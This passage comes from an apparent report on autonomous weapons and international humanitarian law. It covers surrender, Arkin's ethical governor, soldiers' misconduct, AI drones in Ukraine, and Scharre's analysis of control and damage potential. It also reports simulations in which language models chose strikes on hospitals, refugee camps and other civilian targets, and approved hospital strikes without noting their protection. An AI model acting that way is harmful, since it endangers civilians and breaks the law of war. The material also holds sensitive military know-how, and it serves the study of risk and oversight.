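Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, proposes a test that includes whether the opposing force could reasonably discern an offer of surrender in the circumstances. Article 41 similarly protects people whom an attacker "should" recognise as *hors de combat*. Wood infers that the duty varies with the attacker's position. Infantry clearing a trench can see who is badly wounded, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the pilot's duty is lighter. On this reasoning, a crude sensor might reduce its user's duties. However, the duty to take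 feasible precautions still applies, so an army that chose a crude sensor when a better one was available could not easily use that sensor's limits as an excuse.

Sparrow considers several ways around the problem of recognising surrender. Autonomous weapons could attack only people who are firing, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever a weapon came near. Soldiers could carry beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. That might work for ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to have beacons, and a soldier who had lost one could not surrender.

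### The ban on denying quarter

Denying quarter means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. *Denial of Quarter* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the customary rule, which forbids ordering this, threatening it or conducting hostilities on that basis. The rule adds to Article 41, which protects particular people once they are out of the fight, because a commander could violate it when launching a swarm, before anyone has tried to surrender.

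The ICRC thinks using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may breach the ban, depending on the circumstances. It is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale uses, which could be expected to strike many people already out of the fight.

Sparrow asks whether commanders must safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only avoid denying it intentionally, and leaves the question open. The second reading fits ordinary practice better. Soldiers generally have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, and an artillery shell cannot be stopped in flight if someone raises a white flag. But survivors can surrender once a barrage ends. If a weapon keeps searching the same area for hours and attacks anyone who emerges, its user will find it much harder to deny that the operation was conducted on the basis that there would be no survivors.

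The related war crime may be narrower than the rule against denying quarter. A 1999 commentary on the statute of the International Criminal Court, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, says that the strict wording covers only declarations that no quarter will be given, though under the commentary's interpretation it also includes orders and threats. A commander who launched such a weapon without any such statement might break the rule without clearly committing the crime.

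### Could tight limits make attacks on people lawful?

The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. A person's status can change within seconds, and a generalized target profile is unlikely to cover every way someone may show that they are protected. One remedy would be to clear civilians from the area first. Article 36 objects that anyone still there may then be expected to show that they are not a target, when the burden of proof should be on the attacker.

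A comparison with torpedoes supports a more permissive view. Sparrow notes that a heavy torpedo may travel for as long as forty minutes before it hits. If the ship surrenders in the meantime, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target at launch. He applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon on a "tight leash", which quickly reaches one of a few targets already under observation, so the person who launches it can check that none of them is surrendering. A weapon on a "long leash" loiters or roams, and no human has checked whether the target it attacks has surrendered. Sparrow is writing about ethics, but the same difference affects what a user can verify under Article 57.

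An autonomous weapon might be used lawfully against a trench in a war between uniformed armies, where there are no civilians for several kilometres and observers have watched all day without seeing any sign of surrender. The weapon would attack people in the trench for five minutes and then shut down. Its targets would almost certainly be soldiers, and it might endanger the wounded no more than an artillery barrage would. If the barrage would be lawful, it is hard to name an existing rule that would forbid the weapon. The ICRC refers to difficulty and significant risk, which does not quite exclude such a case.

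The best legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is therefore that armies would not keep to cases like this one. States had a similar experience with mines. In 1996 they agreed on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay active. According to the ICRC, most states soon judged these measures insufficient for mines triggered by people and agreed in 1997 to ban them, while mines aimed at vehicles remained legal.

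A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise give up some lawful uses to prevent unlawful ones. Autonomy is also least useful in the lawful cases. According to Sparrow, much of the military potential of autonomy comes from long loiter times and from the ability to attack targets that nobody singled out at launch. If an army may use an autonomous weapon only against a trench it is already watching, and only for five minutes at a time, it could often send a remotely piloted drone instead, unless the enemy is jamming the link.

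## Would machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers do?

Soldiers break the laws of war too, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore compare a machine with the people it would replace, and some expect the machine to obey the laws better.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known version of the argument that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do in the late 2000s. A soldier who hesitates may die, so frightened soldiers sometimes shoot at people they have not properly identified. A machine does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait for better evidence even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime. It also would not kill to avenge dead friends. It can record its surroundings and its own actions, and Arkin hoped that soldiers would behave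 better alongside a machine that could report their crimes.

Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, makes the same case in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), listing rage, revenge and fatigue among the reasons soldiers kill unlawfully. Machines, he writes, would almost certainly "discriminate perfectly according to their programming". But that programming may be wrong or may not fit the situation. Arkin also acknowledged that armies might not build machines that put civilians' lives above the machines' own survival. An army with a few expensive robots has an obvious reason to let them shoot first rather than risk losing them.

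### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin and his students tried to show how software could enforce the laws of war. Their "ethical governor" sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits.

1. The control program proposes an attack, for example on a convoy.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification comes with a degree of certainty. If this falls below a threshold chosen before the mission, the machine does not fire.
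3. The governor checks the attack against a list of prohibitions. Some encode the laws of war, and changing those requires a special two-key permission. Others encode the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about when its forces may shoot. If the attack would violate any prohibition, the governor blocks it and sends the operator the reason.
4. It looks for a rule that positively requires the attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, the machine holds its fire even against a lawful target.
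5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The acceptable harm depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 2 the governor accepts only low collateral damage, and at level 5 it accepts high damage. If no combination qualifies, the machine does not fire.

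Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one mission, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

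These simulations show that a computer can apply rules to facts it has been given. Arkin openly assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, which most critics doubt. If the sensors misidentified a civilian bus as a troop carrier, the governor would apply the rules for a troop carrier and could permit an attack. People also set the scale of acceptable harm in advance, so it has the same weaknesses as any preset limit, and Arkin's team used invented values for it.

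The US Army Research Office funded the project for three years. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the Pentagon intended to use the system.

### How well do soldiers behave?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well and keeps anger under control. Against this picture, he cites decades of psychological research on bias, exhaustion and negative emotions, all of which get worse in danger and uncertainty. Because sensors and AI are improving quickly, he thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people ever have.

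That argument's claim about soldiers is much better supported than its claim about machines. Heller is forecasting how machines would behave, and evidence that soldiers perform badly does not show how well a machine would perform.

The US Army has unusually direct evidence about soldiers' conduct. A team surveyed troops in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006 at the request of the commanding general there, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The survey mainly assessed their mental health, but for the first time it also asked how they treated civilians. It sampled 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben's report for the Army, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007).

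*Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half would report a member of their unit for unethical behaviour. The Army's acting surgeon general said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, but roughly 10% said they had hit or kicked civilians or damaged property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

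*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives a more detailed breakdown of the soldiers' conduct. In 2006, 37% had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13% had needlessly damaged property and 6% had needlessly hit or kicked someone. The figures were almost the same in a survey of 2,195 soldiers a year later.

The 2006 survey supports Arkin's view of what causes misconduct. According to Harben, soldiers with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. This is a correlation, and soldiers in districts with the heaviest fighting probably also met more hostile civilians.

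The survey is a poor baseline for weapons, though, because it mostly covers insults, blows and broken property rather than unlawful attacks. Its closest measure of such attacks is the 6% of soldiers who said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that figure, because the survey doesn't show how many attacks the units made or how many were unlawful.

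Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. In the winter of 2007–08, commanders in one brigade gave their troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, built around discussions of clips from war films. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had been taught about misconduct may have been less willing to admit to it. Even so, the training may have achieved much of what supporters of autonomous weapons hope to achieve by replacing soldiers.

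### What have AI-guided drones done in Ukraine?

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous. The pilot marks an object on the video feed, and the software then steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer describes a model whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. A study from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, likewise concluded that Ukrainian systems do not typically find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

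Most of the impressive figures are about hitting the target. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. Greater accuracy could help civilians, since a drone that misses explodes somewhere else, but an accurate drone can still hit the wrong target. The other claims come from interested parties. The manufacturer told NPR that the technology can make its users "10,000 times more effective". Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, 2026), but flying ten times as many of these drones at the same success rate would produce the same increase.

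Some weapons now seem to do more of the target selection themselves. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, describes the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of over 200 kilometres, as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. An unnamed defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. *KI am Schlachtfeld* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Krone, reports that Ukrainian forces hold to the principle that a person must order each attack, though no law requires it. According to the Hindustan Times, the defence ministry's assurance is that a human decides to use the technology. This is a weaker promise, because a person can decide to use a weapon without deciding what it will hit.

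Evidence of recognition errors outside tests is anecdotal. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was still "raw" and coped badly with moving vehicles. In tests, Maven, an American system that proposes targets to human analysts, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. It did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Those tests are old, and image recognition has improved since.

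The best-documented attack by an autonomous weapon in this war was on 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had no radio link back to the operators. The software on one of them chose a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, as reported by the Hindustan Times, and relies on Ukrainian officers, specialists and investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Their physical evidence is fairly specific. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and two contained a small commercial computer.

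If the account is right, the software may have recognised exactly what its makers intended. People had chosen a petrol station in a city, and the drone then missed what it was aiming at. One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and nobody has published how many autonomous attacks there have been or how many hit civilians.

The record is thinner elsewhere. Heller notes that fighters in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but this does not establish that anyone switched that mode on.

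### Can AI models apply the law?

Arkin's team had to write each legal rule in formal logic. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process the rules and a description of the situation in ordinary language, and armed forces are considering them for planning attacks. These models are quite different from the image-recognition software that steers today's drones, but a future weapon that assesses proportionality will probably need something like them.

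*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and measured how often a model's plan respected a legal constraint that applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 92%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%, and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

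The gap between large and small models matters because a drone whose link is jammed can't use a model running in a data centre. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models further to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and decisions still took 17 to 20 seconds on average. Small models keep improving, so these figures will soon be out of date. One weakness in the scoring is that the three AI models acting as judges, using checklists written by experts in military law, were also among the nine models tested. Since no officers attempted the same scenarios, we can't tell whether a human staff would score higher or lower than 92%.

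*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three older models. In each run, a single model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military targets, a hospital, a refugee camp and three other civilian targets. Google's Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. These strikes were a small share of all choices. LLaMA averaged about 3.5 per run, or 1.4% of its actions if it used all 252 available. The list labelled the targets, so the simulations did not test whether the models could tell a hospital from a military target.

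### Would fewer mistakes make a weapon lawful?

Suppose machines do make fewer mistakes on average, as forecast. An army carries out 1,000 attacks, 900 in open country and 100 in villages. Its soldiers hit the wrong target in 3% of the attacks in open country and 10% of those in villages, which makes 27 + 10 = 37 mistakes. Machines hit the wrong target in 1% of the attacks in open country and 20% of those in villages, which makes 9 + 20 = 29. The machines make fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in villages.

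In this invented example, the machine has the better average but is twice as dangerous as soldiers in villages. The rules on distinction and precautions apply to each attack, so an officer who knows these figures cannot justify sending the machine into a village by pointing to its record elsewhere. Using the machine in open country and soldiers in the villages would cut the total to 9 + 10 = 19.

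The same reasoning can favour autonomous weapons. If the machine is safer for a particular attack and offers the same military advantage, a commander may be obliged to use it, as in Nathan Wood's example of the command centre. Opponents who object to these weapons because machines make errors would have to accept that result. But a better average record does not excuse an attack on a target that the user knows, or should presume, to be civilian.

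### Can an army program a crime?

Arkin's argument works best for crimes that soldiers commit against orders, out of rage or panic, but other crimes are government policy. If a government orders an attack on civilians, some soldiers may refuse, but a machine without emotions will carry it out as reliably as a lawful attack.

Heller denies that autonomous weapons decide anything, because people determine beforehand what kinds of people and objects they will attack. If he is right, a weapon can comply with the law only as well as the people who write its target profile. The target in Zaporizhzhia was probably a propane tank, and a petrol station, like the bus in the ICRC's example, looks the same whether or not it is serving an army. Arkin's two-key lock would stop a lone officer from deleting a rule, but it wouldn't stop an army, because the army would hold both keys.

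AI models can refuse orders, though not reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with eight models and 322 requests that openly invited violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. The best model refused and explained why in 80% of cases. The paper calls such refusals encouraging but fragile. An army that controls a model can also retrain it to comply.

Human refusal is not very dependable either, given how few of the troops in Iraq would have reported a comrade. Still, a massacre by soldiers needs many people to take part, and any of them might object or later testify. (Soldiers might also show mercy towards a lawful target, but that is a separate matter from obeying the law.) A machine's records could replace some of that testimony if the army preserved them and let outsiders see them. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists could read the code that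 specified what the drone was trained to attack, but only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted.

### A soldier helped by a machine

Much of the case for autonomous weapons compares them with a frightened soldier holding a rifle, but they have less of an advantage over a remote pilot. A remote pilot can also hold fire and lose only a drone, since this advantage comes from having nobody on board rather than from autonomy. Remote pilots do still suffer from stress, and Horowitz cites research showing that their rates of post-traumatic stress disorder are similar to those of pilots in a cockpit.

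Software can help soldiers obey the laws of war without choosing targets. It can steer a drone after a person has picked the target, as in Ukraine, and it can record every attack. It could also veto a person's shots. Arkin's governor, a software check designed to block unlawful attacks, could be applied to attacks proposed by people as well as machines. A check that blocks fire near a hospital would be just as useful when an angry gunner is aiming. An attack would then go ahead only if a person chose it and the software didn't block it. This would probably prevent some wrongful attacks, but also some lawful ones, and people who work with such systems may start to trust them too much.

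The advantages that only autonomy offers are mainly military. Autonomous weapons can work without a radio link, and they can act quickly, which is useful in air defence, although automated systems there have also shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz thinks the comparison with soldiers depends on the type of weapon. A munition fired at a known group of targets differs little from existing missiles, while a drone that patrols in search of insurgents can go wrong in far more ways. To find out which arrangement leads to the fewest unlawful attacks, an army would have to run the same missions with soldiers alone, with soldiers helped by software and with autonomous weapons. No such trial appears to have been published.

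## What does it take to control a weapon that chooses its own targets?

A weapon can have lawful uses and a better average record than soldiers and still attack something nobody wanted it to attack. Scharre examines this danger in his 2016 report. He assumes that lawful use is possible, sets morality aside, and asks what operators need to stay in control and how much harm a weapon can do if they lose it.

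### Predicting a weapon and correcting it

In Scharre's account, control has two parts. First, operators can predict how the system will behave where they use it, including the conditions in which it will fail, so they can avoid using it in those conditions. Second, they can correct the system in time if it does something they did not intend. Strength in one part can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a pilot cannot correct a HARM missile after firing it but can predict its target fairly well, while the crew of a Phalanx gun can shut it down if it behaves unexpectedly.

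Scharre counts any departure from the operators' intentions as a loss of control, whether the cause is a software bug, a broken part, a change in the weather or the operators' own mistake. With an autonomous weapon, the danger is an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians, friendly troops or, in a crisis in which no government has decided to fight, enemy forces.

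Risk depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much harm it would do. A weapon that fails less often than a human crew can therefore carry a greater risk if its failures do much more harm.

### How much damage before anyone can stop it?

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system can do before a human can correct it. This depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and one that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks. Damage potential also depends on the delay before correction, which includes any lag in the radio link and the time people need to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. The other factors are how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

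A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. An armed drone carries eight munitions and attacks once every five minutes, and a fault makes it choose a wrong target every time. If a person checks the result after each attack and can prevent the next one, the drone makes one wrong attack. If the operators need 15 minutes from the first wrong attack to stop the drone, it makes three (at 0, 5 and 10 minutes). If nobody can intervene, it makes all eight and runs out of ammunition after 35 minutes. If the army is flying 50 identical drones, all of them meet the conditions that trigger the fault, and nobody intervenes, they make 50 × 8 = 400 wrong attacks.

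Extra ammunition makes no difference here if the operators are quick. A drone with 80 munitions would still make only three wrong attacks in 15 minutes.

Scharre emphasizes the total damage a flaw could cause across all the weapons that share it. Copies of a program all have the same flaws, whereas different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

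An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose 50 human crews each attack a wrong target in one operation out of ten, independently of one another. Together they average five wrong attacks per operation and hardly ever make more than a dozen. If the drones' shared fault appears in one operation out of 80 and causes 400 wrong attacks, their average is also five. But 400 wrong attacks in little more than half an hour could wreck the army's own force or start a war. Real cases would be less clear-cut, because soldiers can share a mistake too, for instance when headquarters sends them all the same wrong map, and drones in 50 different places will rarely all meet the same conditions.

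### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre applies his account to four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, already exist, and the other two are hypothetical drones that would fire missiles and return to base. He then imagines that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars.

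| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | What could the fault do? |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The pilot, before launch | One wrong hit, if a wrong object is near the target during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Drone that asks for approval | A remote operator, before each shot | A missile may go astray, but the operator can then refuse further shots |
| Harpy | The weapon | One wrong hit, anywhere in the wide area it searches for over two and a half hours |
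| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | One wrong hit after another until the ammunition runs out, during a flight of 8 to 24 hours |

Scharre concludes that the Harpy has a greater damage potential than the HARM because it has more time and space to find a wrong target. This doesn't quite fit his own definition of damage potential. Each weapon has one warhead and can make one wrong hit, so the main difference between a single HARM and a single Harpy is how likely they are to hit a wrong target. The possible damage differs more when an army launches several. A pilot who learns of a mistake can decide not to fire the next HARM, but it may be impossible to recall Harpies already in the air.

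The drone that needs approval to shoot can search as widely as the Harpy. When it finds a radar, it sends the target data to its operator, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and the operator decides whether to shoot. This check makes a wide search much less dangerous, provided the operator is paying attention.

A drone that can return to base also creates a danger that the Harpy does not. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because its operators cannot get it back. But an army could send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has begun. If that drone is fully autonomous, Scharre points out, the army may have delegated the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of target. The drone could then cause a disaster by attacking an enemy radar, even if it identified the radar correctly.

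Designers must also choose what a drone does if it loses its link to a human. Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone continues to find and attack new targets, so losing the link turns it into a fully autonomous weapon.

### Why more capable weapons can be harder to predict

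Automated systems are brittle, which means they tend to fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee. More sophisticated software makes a weapon easier to control in one way, because it can handle more situations, but it also makes it harder for operators to know the limits of the weapon's abilities. Anyone can predict what a mine with a pressure switch will do, but a weapon that can find its way through a city has to respond to events that nobody listed in advance, so nobody can predict all its responses.

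Scharre argues that autonomous weapons may behave well nearly all the time, but that engineers cannot check their behaviour in every combination of conditions. If 20 conditions, such as fog, snow or a dirty lens, can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. At one test a minute, testing them all would take two years. With 30 conditions it would take about 2,000 years. Engineers can learn a good deal about a weapon by testing only some combinations, but a dangerous one may be among those they leave out. Eight American F-22 fighters once had all their onboard computers fail when they crossed the International Date Line. The designers knew about the line, but their tests had not revealed what crossing it would do to the software.

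Large programs also contain ordinary mistakes. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can sometimes reduce these to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates its software would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though many may never matter.

Neural networks, the technology behind modern image recognition, learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their designers may not be able to explain a particular result. Scharre describes an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in which networks that usually recognised objects well identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator can often guess what might confuse another person, but would not have guessed that these patterns would confuse a network.

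The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached similar conclusions in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The report explains that engineers could observe how a learned system behaved in many scenarios but could not formally prove how it would behave in others. It also points out that commanders don't want a weapon so predictable that the enemy can easily anticipate its behaviour. Enemies will also try to deceive a weapon, which may cause failures that never appeared in its tests.

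### Does this still apply to current AI?

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2016, but it is still less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of driverless cars whose vision systems were trained in sunshine and may perform poorly in rain or snow.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether software could identify vehicles in radar images from the background alone. On a standard collection of images of ten military vehicles, a modern network was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around each one, and trained and tested the network again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the background was enough to identify the vehicle in most images, a high score does not prove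 that a network has learned to recognise vehicles.

Shaya also used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network scored 96.8% on the kinds of scene in its training images and 22.8% on new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, its score on new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering its accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward angle moved further from those used in training, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

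A more worrying fault appeared when the training images showed all but a few types of vehicle from the new angle. The network usually labelled those few as types it had been shown from that angle. In a weapon, the same fault could lead the software to label a harmless but unfamiliar vehicle as a target.

An operator who knew only the 96.8% figure would have had no warning of the 22.8%. These figures are not the error rates of any actual weapon, however, since telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a car.

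Software that uses ordinary cameras has similar weaknesses. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detection software, all trained on civilian pictures, on footage from military sites in France and Norway. They measured average precision, a score that reaches 100% only if the software finds every object without false alarms. The best result was 29.3%. On a stricter version of the measure, no model exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air.

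Some of these scores are misleadingly low, because the software lost marks for outlining a tank without its gun barrel. Armies can also train the software on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues consider crucial. But when the researchers trained the models further on drone footage of Chinese cities, results improved for views from the air and got worse for views from the ground. An update that fixes a weapon's behaviour in one setting could worsen it in another, so operators may have to learn the weapon's limits again.

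One safeguard is to hold fire when the software is unsure, as Arkin's ethical governor was meant to do. This relies on confidence scores that stay accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes tests in which classifiers designed to abstain when unsure were given distorted photographs and medical images from an unfamiliar hospital system. The further the images were from the training data, the worse the classifiers chose when to abstain, and they became "over-confidently wrong". A separate program could instead watch for changes in conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines such monitors and considers both how well they detect a change and how quickly they react. Both matter for a weapon because the warning must come before it fires.

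Language models, which armies might one day use in weapons that assess a situation, can fail even when the conditions stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 attempt the same tasks five times each. The tasks included web research and airline customer service. Newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable overall. Models often failed at a task they had solved on another attempt, and many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Newer models did, however, estimate their chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules.

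None of those tasks involved weapons, but the results show that capability and reliability can improve at very different rates. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own, and this distinction also applies to weapons.

Rare failures may also occur where they matter most. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on military rules, and their average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. The models seldom refused to answer, but their refusals tended to come on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may attack.

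The head of Anthropic, which supplies AI to the US military, has reached a similar conclusion about the company's own products. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he thought such weapons might prove critical for defence. He offered no test results, but he was risking the Pentagon's business, which makes his warning more credible. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models "for any lawful purpose", which does not address whether they are reliable.

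### Can limits keep the damage small?

Supporters of autonomous weapons could accept Scharre's account and treat it as a guide to safe use. If potential damage depends on area, time, targets and ammunition, an army can restrict all four. In the example of the faulty drones, giving each drone two munitions instead of eight and flying ten at a time instead of 50 would cut the worst case from 400 wrong attacks to 20. The operators could then check the results before sending the next ten.

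Such limits can work even if nobody understands the software. A timer that disables a weapon after ten minutes doesn't have to recognise anything. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, argue that in autonomous systems that rely on language models, some errors matter even when they are rare, and that an independently verified mechanism can prevent the system from acting on them. Such a mechanism is easiest to build when it limits something simple to measure, such as time or the number of shots. A mechanism that blocked every attack on civilians would have to recognise civilians, and could fail at that just as the weapon does.

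Supporters can also argue that removing people prevents some errors, and Scharre agrees that automation may well outperform people under normal conditions. UNIDIR doubts that teaming humans with machines is enough to prevent accidents, because automation can leave operators struggling to understand what the machine is doing. A limit on ammunition, by contrast, works even when no one is paying attention.

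Scharre accepts much of this for very simple weapons in controlled settings but is more doubtful about complex ones. He expects any complex system to fail eventually, so he thinks the military need for an autonomous weapon must be quite high to justify the risk. In 2016 he was not convinced that such a need existed for attack. He argued that even where an enemy disrupts communications, a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link. The war in Ukraine has since given armies stronger reasons to want weapons that work without a link, though it has not made them easier to correct.

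The same military pressures can weaken the limits. A weapon that can fly longer or carry more ammunition is more useful as well as more dangerous. UNIDIR suggests that a commander may also prefer radio silence to being able to watch a weapon and shut it down, because silence preserves surprise.

Strict limits cap the number of wrong attacks, but they cannot make every failure small, because the harm also depends on what the weapon hits. A single missile that strikes a crowded bus can kill dozens of people, and one that strikes a nuclear power's warship during a crisis could do far more damage than 20 that land among empty vehicles.

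## What has gone wrong with automated weapons so far?

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons come from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic firing modes for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces both accidents to choices the Army made long before the war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to investigate the accidents.

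### A firing mode from a nuclear-war system

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode makes Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon. An engineer at the company that built Patriot told Hawley that the logic of this mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran the battle largely without human input. Hawley considers this a reasonable choice for a weapon meant to stop warheads at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk would be worth taking.

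Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to tell apart. In its automatic mode, operators also have few chances to influence what the computer does. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

The Army changed its mind about automatic operation after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to manage each interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the results. But the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported interceptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley wrote a paper that year warning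 about reliance on automation, and says it had no effect. Further warnings came in a field evaluation in March 2000, when Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice, and in an exercise in April 2002, when crews made simulated attacks on friendly forces by mistake.

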